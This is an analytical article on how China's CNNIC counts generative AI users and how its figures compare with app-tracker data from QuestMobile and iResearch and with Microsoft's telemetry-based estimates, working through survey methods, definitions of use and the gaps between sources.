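# The Reliability of CNNIC's Statistics on Generative AI Use in China

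## How CNNIC counts generative AI users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) is the state body that manages China's .cn domain names. It has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year. Since 2024 it has also counted people who use generative AI, meaning software such as chatbots and image generators that produces text, pictures, sound, video or code. The count reached 602 million in December 2025 and passed 700 million in June 2026. Other sources give very different numbers. Microsoft estimates that about 15% of working-age people use generative AI, while app trackers count over 700 million monthly users of phone makers' AI assistants alone.

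CNNIC's figure comes from a telephone survey. Interviewers ask a sample of people what they have used, and CNNIC scales the answers up to the whole country. App trackers such as QuestMobile instead log which apps run on phones and report monthly active users (MAU), the number of people or devices that used a product at least once in a given month. A survey counts a person once however many products she uses, and it can capture use on any device. But the result depends on her memory and how she understands the question. Device records don't rely on memory, but they can count a person with two phones twice, and adding up the totals for several apps counts a person once for each app she uses.

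### The series and its denominators

The series starts with CNNIC's 54th half-yearly report, *第 54 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024), which gives only a percentage, 16.4% for June 2024. A separate CNNIC study of generative AI, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2024), puts the number of users at 230 million. CNNIC's *第 55 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025) gives 249 million for December 2024.

CNNIC's *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025) has a chapter on generative AI users in June 2025, with their ages, education and purposes, but no total. CNNIC published the total of 515 million later, in its 2025 report on generative AI. That total is consistent with CNNIC's other figures. *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) gives 370 million users with a secondary education or less in December 2025, up 48 million in half a year, which implies 322 million in June. The 56th report puts the same group at 62.5% of all users, and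 322 million divided by 62.5% is 515 million.

| Date | Generative AI users | Share of population | Share of internet users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 230 million | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | 22.5% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 53.5% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | over 60% |

The last column shows CNNIC's count of AI users as a share of its count of internet users, which was 1.125 billion in December 2025. The share for June 2026 is based on the assumption that the number of internet users has barely changed since then.

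CNNIC calculates the penetration rate of generative AI as the number of users divided by the whole population of mainland China, including infants. Some press reports wrongly described the 36.5% rate for June 2025 as a share of internet users. China had 1.123 billion internet users at the time, and 36.5% of them would be 410 million, more than 100 million below the published number of generative AI users.

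The generative AI rate is easy to misread as a share of internet users, because CNNIC reports nearly every other online activity that way. In its headline figures for December 2025, generative AI has more users than online games (602 million compared with 573 million) but a lower rate (42.8% compared with 50.9%).

CNNIC's figures for internet use itself show how much a definition can change a statistic. For December 2025, the 57th report gives internet penetration as 80.1% and the share of individuals using the internet, an indicator CNNIC reports for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), as 91.8%. If both percentages applied to the whole population, the gap would be about 165 million people. Excluding children under six, whom CNNIC does not survey, raises 80.1% only to about 84%. A narrower age range could explain the rest of the gap, but CNNIC explains the ITU figure only by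 referring to the usual practice of other countries.

The reported figure for household internet access, the neighbouring indicator, fell from 100% in December 2024 to 90.4% a year later. Households did not lose access on that scale in 2025, so the source or the definition must have changed.

### From phone calls to a national total

CNNIC describes the survey's design in an appendix to the 57th report. The target population is mainland residents aged 6 and over who have a mobile phone or a residential landline, including dormitory phones. CNNIC samples from a list of landline numbers and a list of mobile numbers because neither alone reaches everyone. It treats each of the 31 province-level regions as a separate stratum and samples each independently. Within a province, CNNIC allocates mobile interviews among prefectures in proportion to their resident population, and landline interviews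 in proportion to the number of people aged 6 and over covered by landlines.

CNNIC generates mobile numbers by adding random four-digit endings to every mobile prefix in a prefecture, then shuffles them and dials. Every number in the area, listed or not, therefore has roughly the same chance of being called. The landline procedure is similar, except that interviewers keep only residential lines. Interviews are computer-assisted, with the interviewer working from a script on a screen and entering the answers directly. CNNIC then weights the answers on several characteristics at once so that the sample matches the population structure that provincial statistics bureaus publish. The bureaus' data are annual and the survey is half-yearly, but CNNIC ignores the difference in timing.

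This is a conventional design, and a better basis for a national total than an online panel, which would leave out the people least likely to use AI. One weakness is that CNNIC assumes, based on a study it did at the end of 2005, that internet users without any phone are too few to matter, though this is probably still true.

A larger concern is that people who answer a call from an unknown number and agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. If they are keener on new technology, the count will be too high. Weighting can restore the balance between age groups, for example, but it cannot correct for this difference. CNNIC also does not explain in the appendix how it interviews six-year-olds, or whether a parent answers for them.

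### What counts as use

In a footnote to its 57th report, CNNIC defines a user as anyone who used a generative AI product or service in the past half-year. A single use is enough, so a student who works with a chatbot every day and a pensioner who tried one at New Year each count as one user. CNNIC applies the same window to internet users in general. The window is suitable for measuring reach but not regular use, and it should give a higher number than any monthly count of the same people and products.

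The range of products is also wide. In December 2025, 86.0% of users had used a generative AI app, 41.4% an assistant built into their device, 33.7% a website, 24.7% a desktop program and 22.8% a plug-in inside another mobile app. According to QuestMobile data that CNNIC prints beside its own, average use of phone makers' assistants was only 5.7 minutes a month.

Counting five product types instead of apps alone has a limited effect on the total, though. If 86.0% of users had used an app, that is 518 million people, and the other four product types added at most 84 million more.

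CNNIC does not publish its questionnaire, so the best evidence on the wording is a footnote by 王 and colleagues. They explain that when interviewers asked about "generative AI products" in 2024, they named examples such as ChatGPT, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. This is sensible, since many people use a chatbot without knowing the technical term for it, but it also makes the answers depend on which products are named.

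Some of the answers from that survey are hard to believe. In it, 7.0% of internet users reported using ChatGPT and 3.8% reported using Google's Gemini, or 77 million and 42 million people. Neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot in mainland China. Some respondents will have got around the block, and others may have used imitations or third-party services that borrowed the chatbots' names. Many probably said they used a chatbot they had only heard of.

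### How large the error is

For percentages such as internet penetration, CNNIC gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 9 million people in a population of 1.405 billion. CNNIC's figures differ from those of other sources by hundreds of millions of people, so sampling error cannot explain the differences.

CNNIC's own series suggest that the practical error is several times larger than the sampling error, which is the only part CNNIC can calculate. Its count of online literature users went from 516 million in June 2024 to 575 million in December and back to 513 million in June 2025. Its count of online healthcare users went from 365 million to 418 million to 393 million on the same dates. Some of these changes may be seasonal or real. But because the counts for established activities can move by roughly 25 to 60 million in half a year, a change of 20 million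 in the AI count is weak evidence that use has changed.

The AI questions show a similar fluctuation. The number of people who said they had heard of generative AI products fell from 350 million in June 2024 to 331 million in December. People do not forget such products that quickly, and the drop is larger than the stated sampling error allows. The reported number of users rose by the same amount, 19 million, over those six months, so it is uncertain whether use grew at all.

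CNNIC does not disclose the size of its sample. None of the reports from the 54th to the 57th gives it, and the 57th has no response rate either. The stated error allows a rough guess. For a simple random sample, the largest possible error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of interviews. Setting this to 0.64 points gives an *n* of about 23,400. A stratified and weighted sample usually needs more interviews for the same precision. Press reports on CNNIC's 2025 study of generative AI mention 30,000 respondents, which would fit.

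Two footnotes on small businesses are hard to reconcile with a sample of about 30,000. According to CNNIC, the June 2025 survey included more than 20,000 company employees, and the December 2025 survey included a little over 10,000. If the June sample was close to 30,000, most respondents were company employees, and CNNIC must have relied heavily on weighting to represent the whole population. If employees were sampled in proportion to their share of the population, the full sample must have been several times 20,000, and the stated error should be smaller. Perhaps CNNIC interviewed extra employees for its chapter on small businesses and left them out of the national estimates. The number of employees roughly halved between the two surveys while the stated error fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 points, which supports this explanation, but no published source confirms it.

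### The doubling in early 2025

Between December 2024 and June 2025, CNNIC's count rose from 249 million to 515 million users. Much of the increase must be real. DeepSeek released its R1 model around the Spring Festival of 2025, and its app passed 30 million daily users worldwide in under 20 days. By June, DeepSeek and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, were well ahead of all other products in CNNIC's survey. But a change of method could also produce a doubling in six months.

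All four reports describe the sampling in essentially the same way, so there is no sign that it changed. The time window is less clear. CNNIC states the half-year limit in the 57th report, but 王 and colleagues wrote only that people "have used" such products, and CNNIC gave no window for December 2024. A change of window cannot explain the jump, because if the earlier question covered any use ever, the later one is stricter and would have lowered the count.

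The list of product names might explain some of the increase. The examples CNNIC disclosed for 2024 do not include Doubao or DeepSeek. Someone who used only Doubao in 2024, and did not associate it with ChatGPT or Ernie Bot, could honestly have said they did not use generative AI. If interviewers added these two leading names in 2025, they would have counted new users and also some existing users whom the earlier surveys missed. CNNIC has not said which names it read out in 2025, so the size of this effect is unknown.

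The table below converts CNNIC's percentages into the number of AI users in each age group. The 2024 figures are each group's rate of AI use multiplied by its number of internet users. The 2025 figures are each group's share of AI users multiplied by the total number of AI users.

| Age | June 2024 (millions) | Dec. 2024 (millions) | June 2025 (millions) | Dec. 2025 (millions) | Share of the group's internet users, Dec. 2025 |
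|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 55 | 39 | 174 | 159 | 78% |
| 20–29 | 60 | 60 | 108 | 128 | 89% |
| 30–39 | 50 | 50 | 102 | 132 | 64% |
| 40–49 | 31 | 36 | 65 | 91 | 50% |
| 50–59 | 22 | 24 | 44 | 61 | 28% |
| 60 and over | 8 | not published | 22 | 31 | 18% |

In the first half of 2025, the number of generative AI users roughly doubled in every age group from the twenties to the fifties, and multiplied by four and a half among people under 20. The under-20s accounted for about half of the national increase, although they made up only a sixth of internet users. Their rate of use rose from 21% to around 90% in those six months. In the second half of the year, the number of users under 20 fell by 15 million, while the number in every other age group grew.

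A rise this steep in a single age group looks at least partly like a change in how the survey reached or questioned young people, although teenagers may well have taken up chatbots faster than their parents did, since they can use them for homework. If the number of users under 20 had only doubled, as the number of older users did, the total for June 2025 would still have risen very sharply, to between 420 and 450 million, depending on the 2024 figure used.

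The age rates for December 2024 are also hard to reconcile with the published total. The June 2024 column adds up to 227 million users, close to the published 230 million. The December column adds up to 210 million without the over-60s, so reaching the published 249 million would take 39 million users aged 60 and over. That is a quarter of all internet users of that age, but the rate among people in their fifties was only 10.7%, and the rate among the over-60s had been 5.4% in June. Either the total is too high or some of the age rates are too low. The rate for under-20s is again the most likely to be wrong, since it supposedly fell from 29.1% to 21.1% in those six months. Growth rates measured from December 2024, including CNNIC's own 141.7% for 2025, depend on this questionable total.

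The December 2025 figures are much more consistent. The age groups add up to the total, and CNNIC separately reports 30.9 million users aged 60 and over, which matches the table. As expected, use is highest among people in their twenties and falls steadily after that. The 89% for people in their twenties is high, above the 83.2% of all internet users who shop online. It would be hard to accept as a measure of regular use, but it is believable as the share who used any chatbot, phone assistant or AI plug-in at least once in six months.

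Few internet users under 30 were left to take up generative AI. If all of them had done so in the first half of 2026, the count would have risen by about 61 million. It rose by nearly 100 million, from 602 million to more than 700 million, so at least 37 million of the new users must have been 30 or older, unless the number of young internet users grew. In the previous half-year, the two older groups with the most non-users, people in their fifties and people over 60, together gained 26 million users.

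## What Chinese app trackers show

QuestMobile, a Beijing firm that launched its app database in 2014, is the best known of China's app trackers. Its count for standalone chatbot apps is well below CNNIC's, but its counts for AI built into phones and other apps are several times higher.

### How QuestMobile gets its data

QuestMobile sells access to its databases and prepares reports for stock market listings and investors' due diligence. Its *Company Profile* lists Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Apple and Meta among the companies that use its data, along with investment firms. QuestMobile ranks AI apps owned by three of these customers: ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. These three may like to see high numbers, but they have their own usage logs and would notice large errors about their own products. Investors have good reason to want accurate figures.

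QuestMobile discloses little about its method. In the legal notice to a report on smartphones, QuestMobile (2025) lists its sources as its own databases, public information, data that companies authorise it to use, and a rapid survey platform called Echo. It does not guarantee that the results are accurate or complete, or state in the notice how many phones it observes, how it selects them or how it scales the results up to the whole country. The count for an app may be very accurate if the app's maker supplies its own logs, but readers cannot tell which counts use such logs.

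Some of QuestMobile's method can be inferred from its results. Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* cites a QuestMobile finding that almost 40% of the users who left DeepSeek's chatbot in May 2025 switched to Doubao. QuestMobile must follow the same devices from month to month to measure this. It used GPS and Wi-Fi probes, which detect nearby phones, for a 2017 study of amusement park visitors, but such data would not show which apps people open.

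QuestMobile reports its figures as users, but it seems in effect to count phones. In June 2025 it put Huawei's active phones at 288 million, or 22.7% of the total, which implies about 1.27 billion smartphones in China. Its total for mobile internet users is almost the same. *China's mobile internet insights for q1* (2026), a China Innovation Watch newsletter article based on QuestMobile data, gives that total as 1.28 billion in March 2026, up 1.4% in a year. CNNIC counted 1.121 billion mobile internet users in December 2025, so QuestMobile's base is about 14% larger.

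### Why the totals cannot be added

QuestMobile reports that AI-native apps, which are built around generative AI, such as Doubao, had 499 million monthly active users in May 2026. In-app AI, meaning AI functions within other kinds of apps, such as search or messaging, had 644 million. Phone makers' built-in assistants had 755 million, and AI websites on PCs had 172 million. These figures add up to 2.07 billion, about 660 million more than the population of mainland China. Someone who chats with Doubao, reads an AI answer in Baidu's app and sets an alarm through a Xiaomi phone's assistant appears in three of the four counts.

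QuestMobile does seem to remove duplicates within each category. TechNode (2026) gives 382 million monthly users for Doubao, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. These add up to 679 million, well above the 499 million for all AI-native apps.

Press reports disagree about which month Doubao had 382 million users. TechNode reports that it was May, the same month as the category total, and that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June. May is therefore more likely, and if so, Doubao had about 396 million users in June.

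QuestMobile's figures for September 2025 include a total across categories that counts each person once. The news site Parameter reports 287 million users of AI-native apps and 706 million users of in-app AI, but only 729 million mobile users in all. At least 264 million people (287 + 706 − 729), or 92% of AI-native app users, must have used both. At most 23 million used an AI-native app but no in-app AI.

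The deduplicated count is the fairest to compare with CNNIC's total. For June 2025, QuestMobile reported 680 million mobile users of AI, while CNNIC's total was 515 million. QuestMobile's figure is about a third higher even though it covers one month and CNNIC's covers six. QuestMobile's larger base of phones explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from the kinds of product each source counts.

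### The comparison by product type

Multiplying CNNIC's product shares for December 2025 by its total of 602 million converts them into numbers of people. The table shows these numbers next to QuestMobile's counts for the nearest available month.

| Product type | CNNIC, used in the half-year to December 2025 | QuestMobile, monthly active users |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | 518 million | about 335 million (December 2025, calculated) |
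| Built-in assistants | 249 million | 755 million (May 2026) |
| In-app AI | 137 million | 706 million (September 2025) |
| AI websites | 203 million | 172 million (May 2026, PCs only) |

The 335 million is an estimate from figures in CNNIC's 57th report. Users spent 510 million more hours in AI content apps in December 2025 than a year earlier, an increase of 176.7%, which puts the December total at about 799 million hours. QuestMobile's average for AI-native apps was 143.2 minutes per user. Dividing the total by this average gives 335 million users, if the two figures cover roughly the same apps. That is between QuestMobile's 287 million for September and its average of 413 million for the first quarter of 2026.

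For AI-native apps, the different time windows can explain much of the gap. If both sources are right, about 35% of the people who used an AI app in the second half of 2025 did not open one in December, which is believable for a new product that many people try only once or twice. Some of CNNIC's respondents may also have counted the AI function in a search or video app as a "generative AI app", so CNNIC's app category would include people whom QuestMobile puts in its in-app category.

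The time window cannot explain the other gaps. A monthly count should be lower than a half-yearly one, but QuestMobile's monthly count is three times CNNIC's half-yearly count for built-in assistants and five times for in-app AI. QuestMobile's later date matters somewhat for the assistants, because phone makers had five more months to gain users, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

One reason is that people don't notice AI inside a familiar product. Baidu's AI search had 347 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Parameter, followed by Douyin's AI function with 215 million and WeChat's with 166 million. Someone who types a question into Baidu and reads an AI-written answer has used generative AI, but may well tell an interviewer that they used a search engine.

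The other reason is that a tracker can record unintended use. QuestMobile describes a 2025 update that replaced the search button on the home screen of OPPO phones with the company's AI assistant, Xiaobu. An owner who taps the button to find an app now opens the assistant instead. QuestMobile does not publish its threshold for counting someone as active, but elsewhere in the report it measures use by whether people launched an app, so opening the assistant once in a month may be enough to count.

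The large count for assistants also suggests a low threshold for what counts as use. The five large Chinese phone brands, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Honor, had about 932 million active phones in June 2025. If the 755 million covers only their assistants, about four in five of these phones had an active assistant in May 2026. That share is hard to believe if the count includes only people who chose to use AI, but quite possible if it also includes accidental openings and assistants started from a search button.

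The QuestMobile usage times that CNNIC publishes help distinguish between the two explanations. Users averaged 143.2 minutes a month on AI-native apps, 34.7 on in-app AI and only 5.7 on phone makers' assistants, or about 11 seconds a day. If the 249 million people who told CNNIC they used an assistant accounted for all the time QuestMobile recorded for its 755 million assistant users, they would average about 17 minutes a month, which is plausible for setting alarms and asking about the weather. Most of the other 500 million could then have opened an assistant only briefly or by accident.

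The same calculation gives a different result for in-app AI. If CNNIC's 137 million users accounted for all the time QuestMobile records for its 706 million, they would average about 180 minutes a month, which is unlikely because it is more than people spend in AI-native apps. Unless QuestMobile also counts time spent in the rest of the app, a good part of the in-app time must come from people who used AI but did not report it to CNNIC. These calculations are rough because they combine figures from different months.

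The two sources agree best on AI websites, at 203 and 172 million. People generally know when they have visited a chatbot's website and rarely do so by accident. The agreement is partly coincidence, though, because CNNIC's figure also includes websites opened on phones.

QuestMobile's count of in-app AI users fell from 706 million in September 2025 to 644 million in May 2026, while its count for AI-native apps rose from 287 million to 499 million. Some people may have stopped using AI functions in other apps once they had a chatbot. QuestMobile may also have changed which functions it includes, which can move the count by tens of millions without any change in behaviour.

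CNNIC publishes some of QuestMobile's data, including the minutes of use and the number of apps per person. QuestMobile also describes itself as a major contributor to CNNIC's 39th report, published in 2017. CNNIC produces its own counts of AI users, so these can still be checked against QuestMobile's. But CNNIC's figures for minutes of use can't corroborate QuestMobile's, because they are the same data.

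### Other Chinese trackers

iResearch, a Shanghai research company, publishes a monthly ranking and states plainly that it counts devices. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) gives 438 million monthly devices for Doubao in April 2026, 192 million for Qwen, 102 million for DeepSeek and 87 million for Yuanbao.

| App | iResearch, April 2026 (devices) | QuestMobile, May 2026 (users) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
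| Doubao | 438 million | 382 million | 1.15 |
| Qwen | 192 million | 167 million | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek | 102 million | 130 million | 0.78 |

iResearch's counts for Doubao and Qwen are 15% higher than QuestMobile's, but its overall base is also larger. iResearch's *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026) counts 1.462 billion mobile devices a month in early 2026, 14% more than QuestMobile's 1.28 billion users. The two firms therefore agree closely on what share of devices run these two apps. For DeepSeek, iResearch's count is 22% lower than QuestMobile's, and neither firm publishes enough to explain why. A difference of this size for a leading app is a reasonable guide to how far one tracker's figure for a single app may be wrong.

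iResearch also covers websites, where the ranking is different. Qwen is second among apps but fifth on the web, while DeepSeek is third among apps and second on the web. iResearch attributes this to programmers and researchers, who use DeepSeek on computers. A count of phone apps alone therefore understates DeepSeek's position.

For websites, iResearch publishes only an index, which it defines as a company's daily users divided by the average for the eight companies listed, times 100. The eight values should therefore average 100, but they are all above 100 and average 200. The same is true of the firm's index for apps, websites and programming interfaces combined. Someone appears to have added 100 to every value. If so, Doubao's website has about 1.5 times as many daily users as DeepSeek's, rather than the 1.3 times calculated from the printed values. The error does not affect the device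 counts, but it is a reason to check iResearch's figures before using them.

A third firm, Feifan Research (非凡産研, 2025), ranks the top 100 AI apps by downloads and by monthly users, with separate lists for China and the world. Its rankings include the photo editor Meitu and homework apps such as Zuoyebang. This category is wider than QuestMobile's AI-native apps, so the two firms' totals are not comparable. Feifan also found that most of the apps whose downloads grew most in September 2025 were not the ones that gained the most active users.

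### Men, women and children

CNNIC found that 50.3% of generative AI users in December 2025 were men. China Innovation Watch, citing QuestMobile, reports that men made up 64.6% of users of AI-native apps in March 2026, up 4.5 points in a year.

The 64.6% male share comes second-hand from the newsletter, but it is consistent with the other QuestMobile figures there. According to the newsletter, AI content apps had 446 million users in March 2026, up 61.7%, and gained 120 million male users. Applying the two male shares to the two totals gives an increase of 122 million men. A copying error is therefore unlikely, although the share may describe the slightly wider category of AI content apps and not AI-native apps alone.

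The difference in products does not explain the gap between the two sources. If 64.6% of CNNIC's 518 million app users were men, that would be 335 million men, but CNNIC counts only 303 million male users of all products together. Men might use the apps more regularly than women, which would raise their share of a monthly count. But for this to explain the whole gap, nearly nine in ten of the men in CNNIC's count would have to be monthly users, compared with only about half of the women.

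iResearch's figures are closer to CNNIC's than they first appear. iResearch reports that 56.4% of AI app users are men, but its index of male preference is only 101.2, where 100 means the same share as among all mobile users. The men's share of its whole base must therefore be about 55.7%. In other words, iResearch observes more men than women in general, and men are hardly more likely than women to use AI apps. QuestMobile's base does not seem to lean the same way. In its smartphone report, men make up about 48% of the users of Huawei, OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi phones combined, which are two-thirds of all phones.

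Unlike an interviewer, who can ask, a tracker usually has to infer a person's sex from other data. If QuestMobile's model treats an interest in technology as a sign that a phone belongs to a man, it will overcount men among AI users. This explanation is only a guess, but QuestMobile's figure of 64.6% men is probably too high, since CNNIC and iResearch both found little difference between the sexes.

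Trackers are also weak on age. The age groups iResearch publishes run from 18 to 60 and cover 94.8% of its AI app users, leaving about 5% for everyone younger or older. In CNNIC's survey, people aged 19 and under make up 26.4% of AI users and people aged 60 and over another 5.1%. Many children use a parent's phone, a tablet or a study device, and a tracker may miss them or record them as the phone's adult owner. CNNIC's figure for under-20s has its own problems, but tracker data is poorly suited to correcting it.

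### What download data miss

Firms outside China, such as the American company Sensor Tower, estimate downloads and use from app stores. In China this method leaves out most phones, because Google Play does not operate there and Android users get apps from stores run by phone makers and internet companies. Data from Apple's store alone cover only iPhones, which made up 21.4% of active smartphones in June 2025, according to QuestMobile. In June 2022, Apple's store had 729 million downloads and Huawei's had 909 million, according to China Internet Watch.

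Estimates that cover only Apple devices can miss most of an app's users. *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024) cites a Sensor Tower estimate of just over 4 million monthly Doubao users on Apple devices, while ByteDance reported 26 million across phones and PCs. Scaling up the 4 million using the iPhone's later share of smartphones gives about 19 million. Android users can therefore explain most of the gap, and PC users are a likely source of the rest.

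Coverage has changed little since then. Sensor Tower's 2025 estimates for mobile AI come from Apple's App Store and Google Play, so for mainland China they still cover only iPhone owners. Even complete download data would miss most of what QuestMobile counts, because phone assistants come preinstalled and AI functions usually arrive in updates to apps people already have.

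## What international estimates show

Microsoft bases its estimate on data from Windows computers rather than app stores. It estimates the share of Windows users who visit AI tools, then scales the result up to cover phones and everyone aged 15 to 64. Misra, Wang and colleagues call this measure AI User Share in *Measuring AI Diffusion* and calculate it for 147 economies. For China, it is well under half of what CNNIC's survey implies for the same ages.

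### From Windows computers to the whole population

The basic formula multiplies three terms:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The first term comes from telemetry, the usage records that software sends automatically to its maker. Microsoft checks whether each user visited any of 19 AI tools. One visit is enough to count as an AI user, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the figures. Microsoft's definition is therefore about as loose as CNNIC's.

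Before calculating the share, Microsoft removes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in the month. This excludes people who barely use their computers, which raises the share of AI users. AIport, a newsletter that has criticised Microsoft's figures, wrongly describes the filter as 90 minutes a month on AI tools. A rule that strict would explain much of the gap with CNNIC, since users of AI-native apps in China average only 143 minutes a month on them, according to QuestMobile, and many must spend less than 90.

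The list of tools is a bigger problem for China because it includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao or Tencent's Yuanbao. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%. That figure is believable only as a share of the listed tools, because Doubao reportedly had more than 100 million daily users by then, as AIport points out.

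Microsoft also adjusts for people who turn off the sharing of diagnostic data. Let *α* be the share of a country's users who allow it and *ᾱ* the global average. Where *α* is below *ᾱ*, Microsoft blends the country's own share of AI users, *γ*, with the global share, *γ̄*:

*γ* × (*α* / *ᾱ*) + *γ̄* × (1 − *α* / *ᾱ*)

If a country's users are half as likely as average to share data, its estimate gives equal weight to local data and the global average. This blending raises the estimate for countries where use is below the global average, so AIport's objection that it undercounts use is true only for countries above the average. The paper gives no sharing rate for China, so the effect there is unknown. Chinese data must carry some weight, though, because the estimate for China more than doubled in early 2025, while the global average rose by only 35% between October 2024 and the end of 2025.

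The second term is an index, not the share of people who have a computer. Microsoft counts active Windows devices, divides by Windows' share of all PCs and tablets, and divides again by the working-age population. It then rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 10% and a country at the 90th percentile gets 100%. A country halfway between the two gets 55%, whatever share of its people own a computer. China's value therefore depends partly on how many computers other countries have. The count also misses any Windows computers in China that Microsoft cannot observe, which lowers China's value. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and "partly China".

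To estimate how many people use AI on phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop result by each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, using data from the analytics firm StatCounter. It then adds the two groups and subtracts the overlap, assuming that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent. For example, if 8% of people used AI on a computer and mobile traffic equalled desktop traffic, the total would be 8% + 8% − 0.64%, or about 15.4%.

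Misra and colleagues accept that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, and expect this to cause a slight overestimate. But the overestimate could be large. If everyone in the example who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true total would be 8%.

Microsoft also caps the mobile ratio. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft replaces it with that average, which lowers a ratio just above the threshold by about 44%. The paper does not state whether this happens to China. Regardless of the cap, the ratio describes general web traffic, while people in China use AI mainly through apps.

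### Why Microsoft has several figures for China

Misra and colleagues give China an AI User Share of 15.4% in their table of countries, but 20%, or over 195 million users, in their discussion of DeepSeek. The 15.4% figure pools data going back to late 2024. The 20% figure is the latest value of a three-month rolling average, which was 8% before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. An average over the whole period must fall between 8% and 20%. For example, three months at 8% followed by five at 20% would average 15.5%. The 20% figure better reflects the level of use after R1's release.

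Microsoft's later reports make the series harder to interpret. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* labels the pooled 15.4% as the figure for the first half of 2025 and gives 16.3% for the second half, an apparent rise of 0.9 points. But 16.3% is almost 4 points lower than the 20% in the paper, a difference of about 36 million people, and Microsoft does not reconcile the figures.

Some of the fall may come from people switching products. QuestMobile found that many people left DeepSeek's chatbot for Doubao in May 2025. Those who used no other tool on Microsoft's list would have dropped out of its count while still using AI. Microsoft may also have averaged the second half of the year differently.

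Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 16.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first quarter of 2026, a smaller share than in India or Mongolia. China's rise of 0.1 points was the smallest of any economy in the report, while the world average rose from 16.3% to 17.8%. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since put the world average for the second quarter at 18.8%, with increases in almost every economy, but the article gives no figure for China.

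### What explains the gap with CNNIC

Microsoft's figures exclude people under 15 and over 64. These age limits cannot explain the gap between its figures and CNNIC's in China, though AIport suggests they are one reason Microsoft's are low. If 195 million users are 20% of China's working-age population, that population is about 975 million. Microsoft's 16.3% for the second half of 2025 is then about 159 million people. CNNIC's survey implies 412 million users aged 20 to 59 in December 2025, or 42% of the same population, even before counting users aged 15 to 19 or 60 to 64.

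Even if all 602 million of CNNIC's users were of working age, they would make up 62% of the working-age population. The figure to compare with Microsoft's 16.3% is therefore between 42% and 62%. CNNIC's published rate of 42.8% is near the bottom of this range because it is a share of the whole population.

The difference in time windows could explain more of the gap. CNNIC asks about use in the past half-year, while Microsoft filters its users month by month, so Microsoft's figure may be closer to a monthly count. QuestMobile's data suggest that about 65% of half-yearly app users are active in a given month. Applying this proportion to CNNIC's 412 million users gives 267 million, or 27% of the working-age population. That would close more than half of the gap but leave 11 percentage points unexplained.

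Doubao's absence from the list must account for some of the rest, but Microsoft's total looks too low even for the tools it tracks. Its estimate of 16.4% for early 2026 is about 160 million people. QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users of the Qwen app alone in May 2026, and Qwen is on Microsoft's list under its earlier name, Tongyi Qianwen. DeepSeek had 130 million, though many people will have used both.

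The most likely remaining cause is the scaling from computers to phones. Microsoft's total for all devices is close to other sources' figures for AI websites alone. QuestMobile reports 172 million monthly users on PCs, and CNNIC reports 203 million users over half a year. Those figures include some people outside Microsoft's age range, but a total that covers phones should still be far higher. Either Microsoft misses many of China's computers or its mobile factor adds too few phone users, and probably both are true.

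AIport also notes that Microsoft's estimate misses AI inside apps such as Baidu's search and WeChat. This explains a large part of the difference from QuestMobile's totals, but not a large part of the difference from CNNIC's, because most of the users CNNIC counted had used a generative AI app.

AIport also argues that Microsoft counts people in China who use foreign chatbots through a virtual private network (VPN) as users in other countries. This may happen, but the most popular chatbots in CNNIC's survey are Chinese and don't require a VPN.

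### Growth before and after mid-2025

Microsoft's data are more useful for checking the doubling in CNNIC's count in early 2025. A longer list of product names in CNNIC's questionnaire could have caused part of that increase, but it cannot have affected Microsoft's telemetry, which also shows use more than doubling.

The table compares Microsoft's figures with CNNIC's count of users aged 20 to 59, as a share of the same 975 million people. It leaves out the under-20s, whose numbers in CNNIC's survey are the least reliable. The paper does not give an end date for the rolling average, but its regional figures are for June 2025.

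| Period | CNNIC, users aged 20–59 as a share of people aged 15–64 | Microsoft, AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 17% | 8% (rolling average) |
| Mid-2025 | 33% | 20% (rolling average) |
| Second half of 2025 | 42% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | no survey | 16.4% |

In the first half of 2025, the number of users rose by similar amounts in both sources, about 149 million in CNNIC's data and 117 million in Microsoft's. This is good evidence that most of the growth among adults was real, but weaker evidence of its exact size, because Microsoft's list includes DeepSeek but not Doubao. Microsoft would count someone who had used only Doubao and then tried DeepSeek as a new AI user. Its data also can't confirm the much steeper rise that CNNIC found among under-20s, because Microsoft doesn't break its published figures down by age and excludes children under 15.

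After mid-2025, the estimates differ in direction as well as level. CNNIC's count of users aged 20 to 59 grew by 29% in the second half of the year, while Microsoft's figure fell from its rolling average of 20%.

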